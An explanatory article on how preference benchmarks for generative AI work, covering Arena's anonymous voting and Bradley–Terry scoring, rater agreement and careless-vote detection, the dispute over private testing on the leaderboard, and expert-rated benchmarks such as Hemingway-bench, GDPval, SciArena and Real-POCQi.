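# Crowd votes and expert ratings in preference benchmarks for generative AI: rater skill, consistency and pay

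## What is a preference benchmark, and who rates it?

A preference benchmark is a test that ranks generative AI models by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. The outputs may be chat answers, essays, images or web pages. Most other AI benchmarks use questions with known answers, and a program counts how many a model gets right. Preference benchmarks are for tasks where nobody can write an answer key, so their results depend on who the raters are. The best-known example is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in 2026. It counts the votes of anonymous visitors to a public website. Others, such as Hemingway-bench, use paid, screened professionals, who compare outputs slowly and give their reasons.

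### Why people compare outputs in pairs

Unlike a multiplication problem, a request for a letter of condolence has no single right answer. Hundreds of different letters would serve, and no list drawn up in advance could hold them all. A program can check a letter's length and spelling, but readers care about other things. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the main technical account of the site, point out that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes impossible. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, gave the same difficulty as their reason for using human judges.

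Judges compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten, because one person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. Chiang and colleagues thought it difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. Comparisons don't require a common standard, since a harsh marker and a lenient one can still agree on which answer is better.

Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models whose versions had stayed fixed. Arena lets voters reject both answers as bad, which is an absolute judgement. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share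 of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please but still preferred the same models. This is good evidence for asking people to compare answers rather than score each one separately, though it comes from one website, and the period of stable preferences covers less than eight months. A vote for one answer over another also doesn't show whether both were excellent or both poor, so the top-ranked model may still be bad at the task.

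The method is much older than AI. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a theory of paired comparison in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that most preference benchmarks now use in 1952. Arpad Elo devised a similar formula for rating chess players. Zheng and colleagues applied Elo's system to chatbots in the spring of 2023, with nine models and about 4,700 votes in the first week. Elo's method updates a rating after every game because chess players improve and decline. Most AI models don't change after release, so in December 2023 the site's research group switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which weighs all the results together regardless of their order, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking alone.

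### From a vote to a score

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for a wedding toast. The site picks two models and shows their toasts side by side, without names. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for the left-hand toast, the right-hand toast, a tie or "both bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. Arena scores the models using only a one-line record of each result.

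The simplest summary of many such comparisons is a model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. But a win rate depends heavily on the model's opponents. In the early Arena data that Chiang and colleagues published, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its comparisons with an older version of GPT-4 and 90% of those with Mistral 7B, a small open model. If the site had matched it mostly with small models, its win rate would have overstated its strength.

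The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each model one score, R, and assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and each model should win half the time. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of comparisons. A 200-point lead means 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%, or odds of ten to one. In practice, the scores are unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable.

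The size of a score has no meaning in itself, because adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying the scores by 400 and adding 1,000 as "purely cosmetic", a way to make them look like chess ratings.

The formula doesn't account for ties, so benchmarks need a convention for counting them. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature, gets the same effect by copying every vote and giving half of the tied votes to each side. Ties made up 1,746 of its 20,832 votes, about 8%.

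The early Arena data allow a rough check of whether one score per model is enough to predict the votes. Under the formula, multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C gives A's odds against C. GPT-4 Turbo beat the older GPT-4 68% of the time, or odds of about 2.1 to 1, and the older GPT-4 beat Mistral 7B 80% of the time, or 4 to 1. The product is 8.5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Mistral 7B 89% of the time, and it won 90%. One such comparison proves little, and a single score per model can fail. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pairing drew a different sort of question, no single set of scores could reproduce the results.

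The formula also shows how small the differences between ranked models can be. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A seven-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. In Arena's full table from four days earlier, the top model had 1,526 points and the hundredth had 1,439. By the formula, the hundredth-ranked model should win about 38% of its comparisons with the first.

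### Random and systematic error

Suppose people are comparing two recipes for the same soup, one short and sound, the other long and padded with useless steps. Some voters make random errors, such as misreading a line or pressing the wrong button. These errors can favour either recipe, so they affect the result less as votes accumulate. But if most voters skim and mistake length for thoroughness, they make a systematic error that always favours the padded recipe. A thousand more votes from the same group would only make the wrong result look more certain.

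The table from Arena shows random error shrinking as votes accumulate. The top model, with 4,273 votes, had a margin of plus or minus 10 points. A model with 20,779 votes had a margin of 5, and one with 84,375 votes had a margin of 3. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many votes. Careless voting also pulls every result towards 50%, and collecting more votes does not correct this. If one vote in ten flips at random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of its comparisons will win 66%, and its lead will shrink from 147 points to 115, but the better model will still come out ahead.

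Those margins do not cover systematic error. The rising standards that Chen and colleagues found are an example, if one reads a "both are bad" vote as a measurement of the models. Of the 18 unchanged models that voters judged most often, 17 drew significantly more such votes over time. Collecting more votes each month would have measured this drift more precisely without removing it. The researchers removed most of it by estimating the monthly drift for each model from other models' pairs and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

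### Measuring agreement

One way to examine a group of raters is to give two of them the same items and measure their agreement rate, which is the share of items they label the same way. The rate is simple to understand, but it is easy to overrate because people who pay no attention will still agree quite often. If two raters each choose A at random 80% of the time, both choose A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both choose B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68% of items without reading any of them.

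Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The two inattentive raters' observed agreement equals their chance agreement, so kappa is 0. If they had chosen A just as often but agreed on 84% of items, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

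Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. When Chiang and colleagues had two people re-judge a sample of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, the two agreed 89.8% of the time. But each favoured GPT-4 Turbo in nearly nine out of ten comparisons, so they would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance. Ignoring ties, kappa is therefore roughly 0.5.

Neither measure detects a bias that the two raters share. Two people who both mistake length for quality will agree closely. Low agreement doesn't always mean bad rating, since two careful readers may want different things from a wedding toast. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, criticises the field for treating raters as noisy instruments that all measure one underlying quantity. If tastes differ, averaging over more people gives the average taste of that group,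 so it is important to know who is in it.

### Four kinds of rater

*Whose Gold?* begins with the claim that "every preference benchmark rests on a hiring decision". Arena doesn't hire its voters, but letting anyone vote is also a way of choosing raters. The usual distinction between crowd and expert raters combines five things that can vary separately: the rater's skill in the subject, the care the rater takes, pay, whether the organisers know who the rater is, and who wrote the prompt. The table shows how four kinds of rater usually compare on these, though individual benchmarks differ.

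| Kind of rater | Skill in the subject | Care | Pay | Identity | Author of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Unknown, from none to professional | Left to the visitor | None | Unknown | The rater |
| Paid crowdworker | No proof required | Depends on instructions and checks | Paid | Known at least to the hiring platform | Usually someone else |
| Screened generalist | General ability shown, not mastery of the subject | Usually slow, under instructions | Usually paid | Known | Usually someone else |
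| Domain professional | A degree, licence or work record in the subject | Varies | Paid or unpaid | Usually checked | Either |

Some unpaid raters are experts, and some paid raters are not. LMArena said in 2025 that its voters are unpaid and include subject-matter experts, "people you can't hire through labeling firms". The site asks for no credentials, so nobody can tell how many voters are experts. It is plausible that some are, since Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. These voters are experts only on some questions. A tax lawyer, for example, votes as an expert on a question about tax law but as a novice on one about heart medicine.

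Raters can also be paid novices. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judge every item. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study that trains models on the data, reports that the experts have graduate degrees in the relevant domain. The crowdworkers do the same task but don't need to show such a qualification.

How carefully raters judge is separate from how expert they are. Chiang and colleagues call the two people who re-judged Arena's comparisons "experts", but the two were graduate students at Berkeley judging general chat, which makes them closer to screened generalists. They spent three to five minutes on each item and checked facts with a search engine. An ordinary visitor could do the same, but the site doesn't require it.

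Who the raters are and who wrote the prompts matter most when comparing benchmarks. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built MedArena, a site like Arena for clinicians only. Doctors in the United States prove their status through Doximity, a professional network, or with a national provider number; those elsewhere submit credentials that the site does not verify. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences on their own questions, only about a third of which resembled the factual recall of a medical exam. If MedArena and Arena ranked the same models differently, the reason might be the raters' medical skill or the questions, because hospital doctors and hobbyists ask different things. MultiPref avoids this problem by showing crowd and expert raters the same answers to the same prompts. However, its raters are judging answers to questions they did not ask, whereas raters on Arena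 and MedArena asked the questions and wanted the answers.

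## How do open voting leaderboards collect and filter votes?

Arena attracts unpaid voters by offering free use of leading chatbots. Visitors accept terms that allow the site to publish their conversations, type any request and read two answers. Chiang and colleagues supplied no ready-made prompts because they wanted a wide range of questions and thought people would be keener to take part if they could ask their own. In the data they had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single pair of answers.

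The site counts only blind votes, so it has to keep visitors from learning the models' names before they vote. In 2024 it dropped conversations that mentioned a model or company by name. By July 2025 it was also using a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?", and this filter removed fewer than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). After each vote the site draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

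### Choosing the pairs

A vote between a very strong model and a very weak one teaches little, because the result is nearly certain. Chiang and colleagues therefore designed a rule that favours the pairs where one more vote would shrink the margin of error most:

chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

Here v measures how unpredictable the pair's results are, n is the number of votes it already has, and ∝ means "in proportion to". If two pairs are equally unpredictable but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the first is about 31 times as likely to come up next. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the overall scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

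Arena may never have used this rule on the live site, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, found no evidence that it had. The policy LMArena published in May 2025 set fixed weights instead. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes and 1 after that, while the ten best models had a weight of 3, partly to give visitors good answers. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed extra exposure for new and leading models as an example of these adjustments, but the current one gives no example.

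Since July 2025, Arena has also corrected its scores for unequal exposure by giving less weight to each comparison of a common kind. The correction widened the margins of error, so more models now tie.

Those margins also determine how precisely Arena can rank a model. The site shows a range of possible ranks beside each score (Arena, 2026). In Chiang and colleagues' published method, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its own highest plausible score. In their early data, this put Google's Gemini Pro anywhere from 6th to 18th. Arena now lists a model after as few as 1,000 votes. Judging by the margins in its November 2026 table, such a model's score would have a margin of about 20 points either way, almost a quarter of the gap between the first model and the hundredth.

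### Other ways to collect votes

Design Arena, a voting site for visual design, asks more of each visitor by running a small tournament between four models on one prompt. The visitor judges two pairs, then compares the two winners and the two losers, and a fifth vote settles the remaining places. This ranks all four models with five votes, whereas comparing every pair would take six. But one careless visitor adds five bad results instead of one, all on the same prompt.

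Arena's video ranking began on Discord, a chat service, where onlookers could vote on videos that other people had requested. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes and discarded any later votes. It also kept a separate ranking based only on prompt writers' votes. In March 2026, after video voting had moved to the main website, Arena let only prompt writers vote. They know what they wanted, while an onlooker can judge only how well the video seems to match the prompt.

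More recently, Arena has also collected votes from direct chat, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two random models, and in May it began counting the votes. These votes come with longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It estimated the size of each bias and removed it from the scores.

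### Who votes

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on Arena, an average of 2.7 each. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) reports a total of 2,011,939 votes by 6 October 2024, and the total had passed 3 million by May 2025. It has since grown to 9.2 million in the text ranking alone, partly because Arena changed which votes it counts. In August 2025 it started to include comparisons with models it no longer ranks, and it added direct-chat votes later.

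Much less is known about the voters. Chiang and colleagues expected hobbyists and researchers to vote, and warned that this could bias the results. Arena now says its community includes enthusiasts, students, developers and "everyday users", but gives no proportions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal knew of no study of how an average voter behaves or what motivates them.

The prompts offer some indirect evidence of who votes. Chiang and colleagues sorted theirs into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. Singh and colleagues nevertheless think the site leans towards developers and their interests. They point to a release of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. They also found that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The mix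 of voters therefore changed between 2023 and 2025, and a score that pools votes from both years averages over two different groups. Even Arena Expert, a separate ranking introduced in November 2025 that selects difficult prompts, does not check the credentials of the people who wrote them.

### Finding unusual voters

Arena uses standard defences against automated voting, including bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each IP address. In July 2025 it also began to limit how many votes it keeps for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes.

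These measures do not show whether a human voter is paying attention. Chiang and colleagues published a statistical test for that purpose, which compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It identifies people by internet address. For each vote it computes a p-value, which is the chance of a vote at least this unusual if the person votes like everyone else:

p = (1 + earlier votes at least as favourable to the second model) / (1 + all earlier votes)

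Suppose 99 people have compared a strong model, listed first, with a weak one, listed second, and nine preferred the weak one. If a new voter also prefers the weak model, p is (1 + 9)/(1 + 99), or 0.1. If the new voter prefers the strong model, all 99 earlier votes were at least as favourable to the second model as the new one, so p is 1 and the new vote is not surprising.

One surprising vote means little, so the test combines a person's p-values by a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised in the 1920s:

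M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

A vote adds more to the running total M when its p-value is lower, from nothing at a p-value of 1 to 4.6 at 0.1. The test flags anyone whose M passes a threshold that rises with the number of votes. It runs at five random points in a person's first 100 votes, so nobody can time their behaviour to avoid it. Each check uses a stricter threshold than a single check would, because five checks give five chances of a false alarm.

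With the stricter of the two settings the researchers tried, the threshold after ten votes is 35. In the example, a person would have to choose the weak model in eight of ten such comparisons to exceed it. Someone who voted by tossing a coin would choose it about five times, score 23 and go undetected. The published formula also detects unusual votes in only one direction. If the weak model comes first in the pair, a vote for it has a p-value of 1, however rare such votes are.

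The researchers tried the test on 50 users. They picked 25 abnormal users by hand, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and drew 25 normal users at random from those with at least 50 votes.

| Setting | Abnormal users flagged | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Loose | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Chiang and colleagues describe the test as effective and report a true positive rate of 90%. That figure is the share of flagged users who were abnormal, 13 out of 14 at the strict setting. At that setting, the test caught only 52% of the abnormal users. The 90% also depends on half of the sample being abnormal. If 50 voters in every 1,000 were abnormal and the strict setting performed equally well, it would flag 26 of them along with 38 normal voters. These rates are rough because the trial included so few people.

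The people it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. People who vote rarely are even harder to catch. In the example, someone who votes for the weak model three times out of three gets an M of 13.8, which is below the threshold of 15.0 for three votes. The average visitor had cast fewer than three votes.

The test also looks for unusual votes, which are not always bad. Because it compares votes with the crowd's past votes, it cannot reveal an error that the crowd shares. A person who skims and picks the longer answer will look normal if most other people do the same, while a specialist who notices a popular model's mistakes might look abnormal.

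In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" to remove arbitrary votes. Its announcement gave no error rates for the filter. In January 2026 Arena applied its filters more consistently across all votes and reported minimal changes in the rankings. This suggests that the votes its filters can identify were not distorting the rankings much, but it doesn't show whether the votes they miss were.

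### How much careless votes matter

Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated how much damage careless voters could do. They took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models and treated them all as correct. They then replaced a share of the votes with random ones, to simulate bored visitors, and tracked the effect on three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
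| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. This is less serious than it sounds, because random votes pull scores closer together without favouring any model. The ranks moved because the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so a few dozen changed votes could affect their positions. Llama 2 13B fell two places at 5% and rose above its original place at 10%, which looks like chance.

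Five places can also be a very small difference in score. In Arena's November 2026 table, the average gap between adjacent models in the top hundred was less than one point, so five places would be about four points, well inside the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence against reading much into small differences in rank, but it doesn't show that careless voting would put a poor model near the top.

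The researchers also doubted that a site could find careless voters by looking for people who disagree with others. They asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on features such as reasoning and writing style. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement was low throughout. On a version of kappa for more than two raters, the highest of the 20 results was 0.27, and five were below zero. If conscientious people disagree this much on open questions, one unusual vote doesn't show that the voter was careless. The researchers thought it more promising to compare each person's overall ranking of the models, or to ask for reasons. Both need more effort from visitors, and a site that asks too much may lose them.

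Zhao, Rush and Goyal also showed that deliberate manipulation of the votes is possible.

### Private tests and unequal data

Leaderboard scores can mislead even when voters are honest and careful, if some companies can choose which of their results become public. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that companies were testing unreleased models on the site under code names and publishing only the scores they wanted. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private models from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because the researchers relied on the models' own responses to identify who had made them.

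Testing many versions helps a company in two ways. First, a score consists of the model's real strength with Arena's voters plus some random error, and the highest of several scores probably has a favourable error. When the researchers entered the same model twice under different names, one copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Second, versions can differ in real strength, and a company that tests several can release the one that scores best. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

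A company that runs its own model also receives every prompt that visitors send to it, so it gets more data to learn from when its model appears more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and the 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, 29.7% together. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Private tests also increase a company's share of the data. When the researchers ran three versions of their own model instead of one, the share of prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

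To measure how much training on Arena data helps, researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, as judged by an LLM. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy trained on 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy trained on 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely differed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so the Arena data had improved the model's answers to Arena's prompts without making it more knowledgeable. Part of the advantage may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

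The researchers' last complaint was about retired models. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but they found 205 that had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active. If visitors later ask for more code or more Russian, the Bradley–Terry model will combine results from two different mixes of questions. In a small simulation, retiring one of four models halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the order of all four.

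Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose both facts. Arena also has a financial interest. It earns its money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, and its revenue had reached $100 million a year by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

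### Arena's reply

In its first public response, quoted by The Decoder, LMArena defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version that people like best. In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it promised some changes and disputed six claims.

Two of the disputed claims concern how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, though elsewhere in the same paper they give about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected, fairly, that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary and was not based on real Arena data. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The margins in Arena's November 2026 table support a figure of that size. If they are 95% intervals, the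 highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. LMArena called such gains minimal, but they are not minimal at the top of the table, where seven points separate the first two models.

LMArena also pointed out that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. This is true, but the objection still holds, because a company that can publish the better of two scores benefits from random error such as this 17-point gap.

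LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release. New votes do reduce the part of the advantage that came from luck, but slowly if the old votes still count. A model that was 14 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 3,000 more. New votes will not remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters like best, because they will go on liking it. LMArena considers this a benefit, since it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Whether other users benefit depends on how closely the voters' preferences match what those users need.

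LMArena denied favouring large companies in testing. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy", saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) limited the ranking to publicly available models, so readers could have inferred that other scores stayed private. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not been clear on that point.

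The remaining two claims concern data. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%, but the two sides were mostly using different definitions. In their published paper, Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. LMArena also rejected the claim that Arena data could improve performance by 112% (the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%), because no human had voted in that experiment. The result does show that training on Arena's prompts helps on similar prompts, but not how many points a model would gain on the public ranking.

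LMArena did not dispute that some companies' models appeared more often. It said that it showed the best models more because visitors preferred them, and that the largest companies often had several of the best. That is a reasonable way to run a free website, but it gives the most data to the companies already ahead.

### Rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them in full and part of another.

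| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Private results go only to the company, which may withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several versions, with no stated limit except the site's capacity |
| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportions | No proportions set |
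| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments; the scores correct for unequal exposure |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has responded to private testing mainly by adding a warning label to scores. In May 2025 it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September it adopted a broader rule, and it now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until "enough" new votes arrive, though it doesn't publish the number. Readers can learn from the label that a score may change, but not whether the model was the only version tested or the best of 27.

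Arena also tightened its rules for matching scores to models. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. A company that wants a score before its model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

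Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. In May 2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Its current policy no longer includes that promise and commits Arena only to releasing "a fraction of the data".

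## How do benchmarks with skilled, paid raters work?

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, so the site can't test their skill or ask them to spend long on a vote. Other benchmarks recruit fewer people, check what they know and tell them how to judge. One is Hemingway-bench, a writing benchmark from Surge AI, which sells human ratings and training data to AI developers.

### Hemingway-bench

Surge AI chose the judges from its own workforce. They include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, and all had earned high scores over hundreds of earlier tasks on the company's platform. Surge looked at one score for writing and another for judging other people's writing, which is sensible because a good writer may be a poor judge. But Surge doesn't explain how it calculates the scores. If judges score higher when their colleagues agree with them, the screening will favour people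 with conventional taste.

Some prompts resemble everyday requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and others are harder, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. For each prompt, a judge reads two answers without seeing the models' names and gives each an overall score. The judge also rates eight narrower qualities, including creativity, coherence, truthfulness and humour, and explains the choice in writing. Surge reports more than 5,000 such comparisons.

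One prompt came from a parent who wanted to thank school staff for their help while a child was in hospital. The Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote a speech full of metaphors, and GPT-5.2 wrote a plainer one. The judge chose the plainer speech, saying the other might have suited an awards ceremony but felt awkward for what was basically a thank-you with coffee.

Surge AI turns the comparisons in its *Hemingway-bench* into scores on a scale like Arena's. The table shows part of a 2026 ranking of 35 entries that predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

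| Place | Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,118 | 1,097–1,139 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,075 | 1,053–1,097 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,069 | 1,053–1,085 |
| 4 | Kimi K3 | 1,066 | 1,044–1,088 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,066 | 1,048–1,084 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,061 | 1,040–1,082 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | 1,055 | 1,032–1,079 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,054 | 1,030–1,078 |
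| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1,053 | 1,038–1,068 |
| 35 | Nova 2 Pro | 754 | 724–784 |

Claude Fable 5 has a clear lead, but the intervals of the next eight models all overlap, so their order is uncertain. If Surge uses the same formula as Arena, Claude Fable 5 should win about 56% of its comparisons with the second-ranked model and 89% with the last-ranked model.

Surge's margins run from about 15 to 30 points either way. On Arena, a model needs roughly 1,000 votes for a margin of 20 points. Surge's written account describes ten models, and if Surge spread its 5,000 comparisons evenly over them, each model took part in about 1,000. The two benchmarks therefore seem about equally precise for the same number of judgements, as expected, because the margin depends mainly on the number of comparisons, whoever makes them. More careful judging should instead widen the gaps between good and bad models.

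In an earlier version of the ranking, on Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 1,093 points and Gemini 3 Flash second with 1,088. Their later scores are 24 and 35 points lower. Scores are relative, and Surge had added stronger models in the meantime, so the drop doesn't mean that the judges had come to like the two models less.

### Other ways to use experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs and supplied a finished piece of work for each. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then read the request and any reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the work. Each model's win rate therefore compares it with a human professional, not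 with other models. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, did as well as the human or better 47.6% of the time.

OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of experience, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task.

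SciArena, the site for questions about scientific literature, began with 102 researchers in four broad fields, all of them PhD or other graduate students. Zhao and colleagues required each to have at least two peer-reviewed publications and some experience with AI literature tools, and gave them an hour of training. The researchers asked their own questions and voted on the answers. The site removed bold type, bullet points and other formatting from the answers so that layout wouldn't influence the votes.

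Among these raters, those in medicine have the most formal credentials. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, recruited 149 practising American physicians for their benchmark, Real-POCQi, by emailing people from a commercial directory. Each physician compared answers to questions in their own specialty that other doctors had asked an AI tool at work. They judged accuracy, clinical usefulness, completeness, the quality of the sources and how easily a reader could verify the answer.

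| Benchmark | Proof of skill | Raters | Time per comparison | Ratings per item | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway-bench | Past scores for writing and for judging writing | No figure | Advertised as "hours, not seconds" | Several on at least some items | Paid |
| GDPval | Work record, interview, background check, quiz | At least 5 professionals per occupation | Over an hour | 3 per attempt, 9 per task for each model | Paid |
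| SciArena | Two or more publications, training | 102 at first | No figure | Usually 1, with a second on a sample of 400 | Unclear |
| Real-POCQi | Medical licence and matching specialty | 149 | 127 seconds (median) | 1.9 per question on average | Unclear |

Expert judgement isn't always slow. A physician took about two minutes, while an OpenAI grader took more than an hour, partly because the grader had to read whole reports and spreadsheets. Not all experts are paid, either. The descriptions of recruitment for SciArena and for MedArena, the clinicians' voting site, mention no payment. Both sites instead reward raters with an answer to their own question. OpenAI says only that it compensated its experts well.

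### Checking raters whose identity is known

An organiser who knows the raters can test them before they start. OpenAI used a quiz and SciArena used training to make sure raters understood the rating task, which a degree or professional experience doesn't show. Wu and colleagues report that 62% of MedArena's clinicians had at least five years of licensed practice, which is good evidence that they know medicine but not that they compare answers carefully.

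Once the work has begun, the organiser can check raters' consistency by giving them the same item twice. Zhao and colleagues asked researchers to repeat comparisons they had made at least two weeks earlier, and the researchers gave the same judgement 94% of the time. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, so momentary slips explain only part of the disagreement between researchers. Arena would struggle to run this test because, in its early data, the average visitor had cast fewer than three votes and had no reason to return. SciArena's 102 researchers, by contrast, had cast 13,204 votes by June 2025, or about 129 each.

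Response time is a cruder check. Feng and colleagues excluded 18 ratings that physicians had submitted in under ten seconds. This removes ratings from people who click straight through, but not from those who skim both answers and then wait.

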